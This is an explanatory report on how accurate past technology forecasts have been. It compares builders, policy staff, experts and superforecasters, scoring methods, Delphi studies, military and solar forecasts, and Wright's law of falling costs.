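# Predicting where technology is heading: the records of policy experts, engineers and forecasters

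## Kinds of technology forecast, the people who make them, and how they are scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, how people will use it, or how governments will respond. Ministries commission forecasts before they fund research or write rules, and companies make their own before they build. Many people believe that those who build a technology see where it is going and that policymakers do not. *The four fault lines in AI policy*, from the Washington think tank AEI, calls the claim about policymakers a "common trope" and argues that the reverse is even more true, since people in technology often know little law.

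Artificial intelligence (AI) has intensified the dispute. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a public that finds AI modestly useful and many builders who worry that it could badly damage or destroy humanity. These views need not conflict as forecasts, because the first is about what a product does for an ordinary user today and the second is about what later systems might do.

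Nobody can test the usual claim that some people predict technology more accurately than others without knowing who is being compared with whom, on what kind of forecast, and over what period. A chip designer might predict next year's chips accurately but be very poor at predicting what voters will tolerate in twenty years.

### Capability, adoption and politics

A **capability forecast** predicts what a technology will be able to do, for example, that by 2030 a delivery drone will carry a two-kilogram parcel twenty kilometres through heavy rain without a pilot. An **adoption forecast** predicts how widely or how soon people will use the technology, or what effects its use will have, for example, that by 2030 drones will deliver one in ten parcels in American cities. A **political forecast** predicts how governments and the public will respond, for example, that by 2030 the US aviation regulator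 will let drones fly over homes at night.

Each of these requires different knowledge. An engineer who knows how batteries behave in the cold may not know what a van driver costs per parcel or how many households will complain about the noise, and a drone that works perfectly can still find no customers.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute part of the disagreement about advanced AI to people using the same name for different things they are forecasting. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put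 the machines to work, was 2116. Different wordings of the same definition moved answers by ten to fifteen years, so wording alone probably does not explain the 69-year difference.

Political forecasts draw on another kind of experience. In Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), Chris Lehane of OpenAI offers the forecasting rule that politicians follow the voters and move very quickly once they see opinion shift. Knowing how to train a model does not help anyone apply this rule.

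### Builders, policy staff, domain experts and superforecasters

A **builder** is someone who designs or makes the technology being forecast, such as an engineer, a machine-learning researcher or a member of an AI company's technical staff. **Policy staff** advise on, write or analyse public policy on a technology without building it, and work in government, think tanks or campaign groups. A **domain expert** has specialist knowledge of the field and may or may not be a builder. A **superforecaster** is a generalist with a measured record of accuracy in past forecasting contests.

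One person can belong to two of these groups. An engineer who leaves a drone company to write rules at the aviation regulator has a builder's training and a policy job. An economist who studies parcel delivery is a domain expert on the adoption question but an outsider on the battery question. So we may learn nothing about builders and policy staff from a study that compares "experts" with "non-experts".

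People within each group also disagree. Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* divides people in AI policy into those who expect systems that can do all human cognitive labour to arrive soon and those who treat such systems as impossible or refuse to take the idea seriously. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. The average view among "the builders" can therefore be a poor guide to what any one of them believes.

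### How to score a forecast

To be scored, a forecast needs a probability, a date and a rule for its **resolution**, the settling of the question by an observed outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told a panel reported by the Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. He thinks high-status forecasters have little reason to be more exact, since they can at best tie and may well lose face. Vague wording can make even a very short-range forecast hard to score, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says the problem is often worse at long range.

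The usual measure is then the **Brier score**, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). As an example with invented numbers, suppose an engineer and a policy analyst both answer the three drone questions, and by 2030 the drone works but neither of the other two events has happened.

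| Question | Outcome | Engineer's probability | Engineer's squared error | Analyst's probability | Analyst's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flies in heavy rain | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| One in ten parcels | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Night flights over homes | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.22** | | **0.10** |

The analyst's overall score is clearly better than the engineer's. But the engineer forecast capability much better, and did worse only on adoption. The bottom row alone doesn't show this, which is a good reason to score the kinds of forecast separately. The engineer's overall score is only slightly better than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% to every question.

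**Calibration** is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Three questions are far too few to measure this. A good forecaster also needs what researchers call **discrimination**, which is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If one country in ten on a list will acquire nuclear weapons, a forecaster who answers 10% for every country is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, because Pakistan gets the same probability as Iceland.

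A forecaster may score well only because the questions were easy, so forecasts also need to be compared with rules that require no expertise. The simplest is the **no-change forecast**, which predicts that a quantity will stay where it is. This rule is hard to beat when change is rare. If 12% of the countries on a list change their status, a forecaster who gives every country a zero probability of changing earns a Brier score of 0.12.

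Quantities in technology often change, and when they do, **trend extrapolation**, which continues a measured past trend, is a harder test than a no-change forecast. Suppose a drone battery costs $100 and its price has fallen by a fifth every year. For five years from now, the no-change forecast is $100 and the trend gives about $33. If an engineer predicts $60 and the price turns out to be $35, the engineer is off by $25, which is much better than the no-change forecast's error of $65 but much worse than the trend's error of about $2.

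Many older technology forecasts give a date or a quantity without a probability, so they cannot be given a Brier score. Evaluators can still measure how far off each forecast was, in which direction, and whether a simple rule would have come closer.

### Tetlock's experts and the first superforecasters

The best-known test of expert forecasting covered politics and economics. Tetlock ran it for almost twenty years and published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The test collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The first chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, describes the experts as professionals from universities, government and think tanks, so they were much closer to policy staff and domain experts than to builders.

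According to the economist Jason Collins's summary of the book (Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*), each question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years in their field.

Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were the most accurate. Experts forecasting in their own specialty did no better than experts from other fields.

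People often overstate this result by retelling it as proof that experts know no more than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Collins points out that Berkeley undergraduates answered the same sort of questions and did far worse than the experts. He also relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that all three answers were plausible, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as growth of a million per cent. The test therefore left out the easy questions, on which knowledge shows most clearly. This objection applies only to the comparison with the chimpanzee, because the simple extrapolation rule was tested on the same three answers. The comparison with the rule is the one that matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for advice.

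The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the better group "foxes", who combined many sources and doubted themselves, and the worse group "hedgehogs", who applied a single big idea everywhere with great confidence. After a surprise, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount they should have under probability theory, and hedgehogs by 19%.

The experts had answered anonymously, with nothing to win. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, later ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, with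 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, took its 60 best forecasters from the first year, roughly the top 2%, and put them in five teams of twelve, calling them superforecasters. If their scores had been due to luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they did not. In the first week of a question they scored 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. These are Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5. Some of the gap may come from working in teams or from being called superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the same people would have done without the label.

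Superforecasters' advantage over professionals is smaller than its reputation suggests. According to a newspaper leak, they beat intelligence analysts by 30%. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, traced the figure to an unpublished study that used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. When both groups' forecasts were combined the same way, the gap was about 10% and not statistically significant. The review also cites a project on 217 questions about infectious disease, in which experienced forecasters beat the average expert by 3% and experts with forecasting experience did best.

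Less of this carries over to technology than people who cite it tend to assume. Both projects dealt mostly with political and economic events over months or a few years. Neither compared people who build technology with policy staff, a comparison that doesn't apply to questions like Berlusconi's resignation. Leech and Yagudin also warn that in extremely technical fields, outsiders may not even understand the question.

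A small offshoot of Tetlock's expert study provides limited evidence about longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would become declared nuclear powers, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057, but had no advantage at predicting which borders would move (0.097 against the generalists' 0.092). The follow-up paper *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* adds that the specialists' lead on nuclear weapons was larger for forecasts further into the future. The samples were tiny, with only four of the thirteen participants in 1988 and eleven of the thirty-four in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists.

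Still, the contrast may carry over to technology. A bomb programme needs years of physical preparation that a specialist can recognise, whereas a single war can move a border. If technology works the same way, builders should have their largest advantage when forecasting capability and little or none when forecasting politics. This is a guess from a neighbouring field, but two sources offer more direct evidence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares specialists with superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. An expert panel in 2025 and 2026 put the same AI questions to policy staff and builders.

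### The inside view and the outside view

Builders know more about their own project than anyone else does, and this can make their forecasts worse. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned this in the 1970s from a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls that the team had a detailed outline and a couple of finished chapters when he asked everyone to write down how long a full draft would take. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

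Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He rated the present team slightly below average, and it took eight more years to finish the book.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the first way of estimating the **inside view**, which means reasoning from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the chapters already written and the skill of the team. Taking the **outside view** means setting those details aside at first and looking at what happened in a class of similar past cases. Kahneman treats the near-perfect match in his own story as a fluke. He finds it instructive that Fox knew the history of the other teams and had still written down an estimate close to everyone else's. Fox had not connected that history with his own project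 until somebody asked.

The outside view has a weakness in technology forecasting, because the thing being forecast may have no close precedent. Delivery drones could be classed as aircraft, consumer gadgets or courier services, and each class has a different history and so gives a different starting estimate. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the method works best when there are many past cases to count. He therefore thinks people have it backwards when they argue that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen a sudden leap to human-level AI.

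He also complains that the term "outside view" now covers trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. Using the term this way gives these practices the reputation of a method that counts similar cases, though they often count none. A policy analyst who dismisses an engineer's forecast "on the outside view" should be able to name the similar cases.

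## Forecasts twenty to thirty years ahead, written for governments

Governments commit money to weapons, power stations and research long before they see any return, and since the 1960s they have wanted forecasts that look equally far ahead. The forecasters ranged from the director of a NASA laboratory to a novelist. Many of the dates they forecast for have now passed, and a few evaluators have counted how many of the forecasts were right.

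### The RAND study of 1964

The best-known early attempt came from RAND. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) questioned six panels of experts about scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people and 82 replied, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians or logicians, 12 economists and 9 social scientists. The other ten included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

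These forecasts used the **Delphi method**, which dates from the late 1940s, according to RAND's own later critique of it. The participants never meet. Each answers a questionnaire alone, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary, and each participant may then revise their answers. According to a US Department of Defense paper, anonymity is meant to avoid the problems of meetings: people of high rank or forceful personality can sway the others, some members fear losing face if they drop a view they have stated aloud, and many drift towards the majority.

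In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years, and they reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second, each panellist spread the probability of each item happening across a series of future periods. The organisers used these estimates to calculate the year by which each panellist gave the item a 50% chance of having happened, then took the median of those years and the range covering the middle half. For the chemical control of heredity, the median was 1993 and the range was 1982 to 2033.

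The third questionnaire reported how far the panel agreed and asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it. The fourth gave everybody the minority's reasons and asked for a final date. One reason for expecting a long delay on heredity was that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach. The panel considered this and settled on 2000, with a range of 1990 to 2010.

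The panels sometimes revised their forecasts by decades. The median date by which they expected drugs that change personality to be widely accepted moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, even though the minority argument in the last round favored a later date. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item between rounds and could only guess how much the clearer wording had contributed. Across all the repeated questions, the range of opinion typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width, though closer agreement does not guarantee a correct date. Between 36% and 53% of each panel's members answered only one of the four questionnaires, so part of the agreement may come from changes in who was answering.

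Several of the forecasts are clear enough to set against what happened.

| Forecast in 1964 | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | The Intelsat network covered the globe by 1969 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Nobody had built one by 1984, or by 2000 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No fusion reactor was supplying electricity by 2000 |
| People land on Mars | By 2000 | Nobody had |
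| Gene modification can correct some hereditary defects | 2000 | French doctors reported success with an inherited immune disorder in 2000 |
| World population of 4.3 billion | 1984 | About 4.8 billion |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

Not every late arrival should count as an error, because most of the dates are years by which the typical panellist thought the event as likely as not to have happened. Even a perfectly calibrated panel should therefore see about half its events come late. Gordon and Helmer obscured this by also presenting the results as unqualified descriptions of "the world of 1984" and "the world of 2000". But they did ask three of the panels for the year by which they were 90% confident, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year. By that ratio, an event with even odds by 1984 should have been 90% likely by 2000, and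 the Moon base is late even by this more lenient standard.

The space panel agreed closely on events less than fifteen years off because, Gordon and Helmer thought, the specialists expected to keep to a firm timetable. Relying on that timetable was the inside view, and it worked for a while. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Then the United States cut its space budget, and the bases and Mars flights that came next on the timetable never happened. One government's decision made several forecasts wrong at once, so they shouldn't count as independent mistakes about engineering.

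The weapons panel's forecasts depended heavily on government decisions. Gordon and Helmer asked the panellists when each weapon would be ready if things went on as they were, and when it would be ready if the government ordered a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. When the panellists then had to give a single date, and so had to guess what the government would do, their answers became about 30% less precise.

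The panel knowingly departed from the population trend because it expected growth to slow, and its whole range of estimates lay below an extrapolation of past growth. The world had about 3.1 billion people in 1963, and the population was growing by roughly 2% a year. At that rate it would have reached about 6.4 billion in 2000. That is 0.3 billion too high, but the panel's estimate was a billion too low.

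Later users of the method were also disappointed. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling describes how researchers later asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The book listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century, and it made Kahn the leading figure in futurology. Both men worked on policy rather than building technology.

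Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the list's hundred forecasts. A forecast passed if the judges rated it both good and timely, which meant that the innovation had to have arrived before the century ended. Fewer than half passed. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were right in computing and communications, but the share was below about 50% in each of the other fields, which included transport, health, materials and defence. The exact percentages mean little because each field had only about eleven forecasts on average, but the gap between 80% and the rest is large. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reviewed Albright's scoring and considered the method reasonable.

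Most of the misses overestimated progress. The economist John Kay points out that no artificial moons light our cities, nobody lives in undersea colonies, and we have no significant influence on the weather. Automated grocery stores were a different kind of miss, because engineers could have built them but shoppers did not want them. Kay thinks anyone in 1966 who projected the pace of the past would have expected too much in almost every field, and too little only in electronics. This fits with Albright's 80%, because a forecaster gets full marks on a pass-or-fail score if an innovation arrives on time, even if it then spreads ten times as far as the forecaster imagined.

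Albright attributes the success in computing to trends that were already visible. By 1967 computers and communications equipment had been getting more capable and cheaper for years, and anyone could extrapolate the trend. Falling costs also sustained it by letting more people experiment with the equipment and contribute improvements. Undersea colonies had no such trend to extrapolate. If Albright is right, Kahn and Wiener didn't need to understand much electronics to forecast it well. But computing alone can't establish this, because it differs from transport and medicine in many other ways. For example, a new program needs no clinical trial or right of way. A better test would be a physical technology with an equally steady trend.

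### Military technology in 2020

A later study found a similar split between fields. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for works from the 1990s that described the weapons and equipment of 2020. They were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, and they wanted to know whether such forecasts could guide long-term research. They kept five sources:

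- a magazine article by the journalist Richard Newman
- a report by Michael Vickers for a defence think tank
- a book by Michael O'Hanlon, published by the Brookings Institution
- the findings of a project run by Army officers
- a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer

They extracted 81 statements from these, mostly about ground warfare. Two examples are that a robotic vehicle would serve as a scout and that swarms of armed drones could destroy many targets.

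Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields. A technology counted as available if, in any advanced country, a complete system had passed its tests, a company was selling it, or someone was using it, even experimentally. It did not have to be common or to have been used in combat. Kott and Perconti chose this rule so that forecasters would not lose marks merely because no war had broken out. Graders could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true", though most gave 0 or 1. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing grade, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

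The average was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements were at least half true. Forecasts scored 0.95 on sensors and 0.94 on cyber and electronic warfare, but 0.66 on vehicles and aircraft and only 0.50 on weapons for shooting at visible targets. The information technologies averaged 0.87 and the physical ones 0.65. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, whether or not half-true statements count as correct. These forecasters, writing three decades after Kahn and Wiener, also did best on electronics.

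The lowest score, 0.50 for the nine statements about shooting at visible targets, partly reflects disagreement among the forecasters and is not simply a sign of over-optimism. Peters expected both lasers and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while O'Hanlon predicted that neither would be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. All these statements went into the same average, so about half of them had to fail whatever happened.

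Kott and Perconti also tried a more generous measure, counting a forecast as correct if it had at least pointed to a line of research that was still active and had advanced a good deal. By this measure, 89% were correct. It may be useful to a research manager, but it is a weak test of a forecast, since a forecast of fusion power would have passed it in any year since 1964.

### Method, field and horizon

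These hit rates look very high compared with those reported in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). According to Kott and Perconti's summary of the results, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

Much of the difference may come from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length on either side. A twenty-year forecast for 2020 would need the event to occur between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it had come. O'Hanlon, for example, forecast a precision-guided mortar round, which the Swedish army already had in the mid-1990s. That forecast passes under Kott and Perconti's rule and fails under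 the 30% rule, but neither grade measures O'Hanlon's foresight well.

Fye and colleagues looked at nine attributes that might explain accuracy, including the field, the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate than those over longer ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that expert forecasts named the most events that eventually happened, while numerical trends were better at predicting when. Trends may do better on timing partly because they already reflect the usual delays in finding money and customers.

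According to New Space Economy, a follow-up for the US Defense Department enlarged the collection to 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and the analysts could check 1,055 of those forecasts. Forecasts about computers, autonomous systems and robots again did better than those about other technologies.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, then applied the 30% rule to forecasts looking ten years or more ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work and chose the documents, including the 1964 RAND study and *The Year 2000*. The documents covered the economy, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could check 435 of them. Trend analysis was again more accurate than expert opinion, and forecasts of the economy were the least accurate. Forecasts looking more than twenty years ahead were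 as accurate as those looking ten years ahead.

This result and that of Fye and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Mullins compared long forecasts only with one another, so accuracy might fall during the first ten years and then level off. The rule also gets more lenient with distance. A ten-year forecast must come within three years of the right date and a thirty-year forecast within nine, so the two could have equal hit rates even if the thirty-year forecasts were three times as far off.

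Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which is surprising given the forecasts of Moon bases that were never built. The reason may be that Mullins measured error as the gap between the predicted date and the date the event occurred. A Moon base that was never built has no such date, so this measure leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts.

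### Problems with scoring old forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019) examined these studies in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that very little can be learned from them. The most basic difficulty is vague wording. The RAND panel predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet makes this true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecast about personality drugs is also vague. American doctors were prescribing tranquillisers on a huge scale in the 1970s, and a grader could reasonably count these as a hit or as irrelevant.

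Graders who know the outcome tend to let it influence how they read such sentences. Kott and Perconti's scientists had to decide in 2018 what a novelist had meant in 1991, and once a scout robot exists, it is easy to believe that the novelist meant that robot. Mullins tried to limit the problem with written rules for interpreting vague terms, a rating of how much interpretation each forecast had needed, and a second analyst who checked the first one's work. These steps make the grading more consistent, but all the graders still knew how things had turned out. Fully solving the problem requires writing the resolution rule before the event.

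The graded forecasts are also an unusual sample. Kott and Perconti discarded works and statements that were too vague, Open Philanthropy picked documents partly for their analytical rigour, and Mullins left more than two-fifths of the assessable forecasts unchecked for lack of time or evidence. It is hard to say which way this selection biases the scores. Choosing rigorous documents probably raises them, but discarding vague forecasts may well lower them, because vague forecasts are hard to get wrong.

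Evaluations usually drop the forecasters' stated confidence as well. Kott and Perconti turned sentences such as "technology X might be available if research Z succeeds" into a plain claim that X would be available by 2020. This makes cautious writers look bolder than they were, so they get too much blame for a miss and too much credit for a hit.

These hit rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, but Muehlhauser finds both studies' models of a random guess unconvincing.

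A forecast of a measured quantity allows a better test, because it can be compared with simple rules. Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so the forecast was off by about 10 and beat two such rules. Assuming no change from the 1972 level of about 327 would have been off by about 43. Extending the previous decade's trend, a rise of a little under one part per million a year, would have given about 352 and been off by about 18. Hardly any of the forecasts about inventions allow a comparison like this, because something that doesn't exist yet, such as a Moon base, has no past trend to extend.

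Finally, none of these scores penalises a forecaster for developments missing from the list. Kott and Perconti regard this as a profound limitation, since a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may suffer as badly as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. Gordon and Helmer conceded from the start that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says that a forecast need not be accurate to succeed. A planner may reasonably accept this, because a wrong forecast can still prompt useful preparations, but someone choosing between two advisers needs to know which is more often right.

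### Who wrote the forecasts

None of the statistical studies recorded the forecaster's profession. Fye and colleagues coded nine attributes and Mullins coded six. The closest attribute in either study was the type of publication, which separates government reports from industry association reports, but engineers write for both. The "expert opinion" that trends beat in these studies may therefore have come from economists, retired generals or people who build the technology.

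The RAND study could have compared two groups, since its participants included 37 engineers and physical scientists and 21 economists and social scientists. But Gordon and Helmer published the median of each panel, which combines everyone's answers, and they let volunteers from other panels join in. One participant objected, preferring a single expert's opinion to several experts' opinions diluted by "incompetent guessers". The medians don't show whether that participant was right.

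Kott and Perconti's study comes closest to testing forecasters who do not build technology themselves. Its five sources came mainly from a journalist, think-tank analysts and Army officers, and about three-quarters of what they expected for 2020 existed by the time the scientists graded it. This is good evidence against the strong claim that only engineers can see where technology is going. But nobody graded a list by engineers in the same way, so the result doesn't show that engineers would have done worse. Kott and Perconti declined to compare the five sources with one another because they thought it unfair to hold a novel to the standard of a forecast or to ignore O'Hanlon's long discussions of uncertainty.

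The authors' backgrounds are also a poor guide to where their ideas came from. Newman compiled forecasts from a wide range of published sources, and O'Hanlon worked through the science behind each weapon, so both probably relied on what engineers had already written. A policy writer who works this way has to choose which engineers to believe, and a score for the finished list doesn't show how much of the result is due to that choice and how much to the engineers' own forecasts.

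## The falling price of solar power

Solar panels are a test case from outside computing for Albright's view that a steady fall in cost makes a technology easier to forecast. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost of solar power has fallen more than a thousandfold since its first commercial use in 1958. In most official projections, forecasters assumed that the fall was nearly over.

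### The International Energy Agency's projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments on energy. Policymakers around the world read its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, which projects energy use decades ahead. According to Energy Bulletin, the agency projected in 2000 that the world would have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020. A gigawatt is about the capacity of one large nuclear reactor. pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015) and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) cover two later editions.

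| Edition | Central projection | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW of solar in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW by 2020 |
| 2015 | 144 GW a year of all renewables through 2040 | More than 550 GW in 2024 |
| 2018 | Yearly solar additions declining to 90 GW by 2035 | More than 400 GW in 2024 |

The errors all run in the same direction. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations and then kept yearly installations flat from there. This was close to a no-change forecast, even though yearly installations had been growing rapidly for decades. In the 2015 edition, the agency forecast a small rise from the 130 gigawatts of renewables installed in 2014. In the 2018 edition, it forecast that additions would shrink, which was slightly less accurate than forecasting no change.

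The agency replies that these are not forecasts. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes an exasperated critic who says the agency explains every error by saying that it was not forecasting. Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* (2019) explains that the central scenario, which the agency renamed the Stated Policies Scenario that year, aims to show the outcome of policies that governments have already set out. If governments then add new subsidies every year, such a scenario will be too low every year, even if the analysts made no mistake about the technology.

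This defence is partly right, because the scenario does follow policy. After the Trump administration removed tax credits for wind and solar, the 2025 edition cut projected American renewable capacity for 2035 by 30%, according to IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook* (2025). But policy can't account for all of the error, because the projections also depend on assumptions about financing costs, which are not stated policies. When the agency changed those assumptions for wind and solar projects in 2020, its projections rose significantly, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*.

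The agency also publishes short-range outlooks for renewables that it does call forecasts. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* describes how much these changed between 2020 and 2022. Some of that revision reflects new policies after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it is weaker evidence than it first looks. Cost projections are a better test, because analysts also made them for scenarios with very strong climate policy.

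### Projections of cost

Way and colleagues looked only at the most favourable of these scenarios, with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technical progress. The projected costs of solar power were still consistently too high, both from the IEA and from **integrated assessment models**, computer models of the economy, energy and climate that inform the UN's climate reports.

Nine modelling teams produced a total of 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Because these rates compound, a solar system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6%. At the actual rate, it cost $20.

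Part of the reason is how the models work. Many of them calculate the cheapest mix of energy sources on the assumption that future costs are known exactly. If solar gets cheaper as people install more of it, the model may add an unrealistic amount of solar almost at once. Modellers prevent this by capping the speed of installation and setting a minimum cost. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such minimums, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* also cites out-of-date cost data and models that left out technological learning altogether.

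### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a rule for the cost of aeroplanes that forecasters now apply to many products:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Cumulative production is everything made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how fast the cost falls with experience. When cumulative production doubles from *x* to 2*x*, the cost becomes a × (2x)^(−b), which is 2^(−b) times the old cost. Each doubling therefore cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), however much the industry has already made. Going from one gigawatt to two cuts the cost by the same percentage as going from 500 to 1,000.

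Two of Way and colleagues' long-run averages are enough for an example. The cost of solar electricity has fallen by about 10% a year, while output has grown by 44% a year. If both trends are steady, *b* is the ratio of their logarithms:

b = −ln(0.90) / ln(1.44) ≈ 0.105 / 0.365 ≈ 0.29

Since 2^(−0.29) is about 0.82, the cost falls by about 18% with each doubling. At 44% annual growth, production doubles every 1.9 years, or about 5.3 times in a decade, so a cost of $100 falls to about $35. This result depends considerably on *b*. climatechange.ie's *Wind and solar power are on track to exceed expectations again* gives a fall of 22.5% per doubling for the panels alone. At that rate, *b* is about 0.37 and $100 falls to $26.

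Both results are too high, but much closer to the actual $20 than the models' $77. The comparison unfairly favors the rule, because the long-run averages include figures from the 2010s that weren't available in 2010. But Way and colleagues report that a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010, which used Wright's law, was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models at the time.

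### Testing the rule on other technologies

Solar might have been chosen because the rule happened to work for it. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues therefore tested six rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, then compared its forecasts with the actual costs in later years. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so that forecasting twice the true cost counted the same as forecasting half of it.

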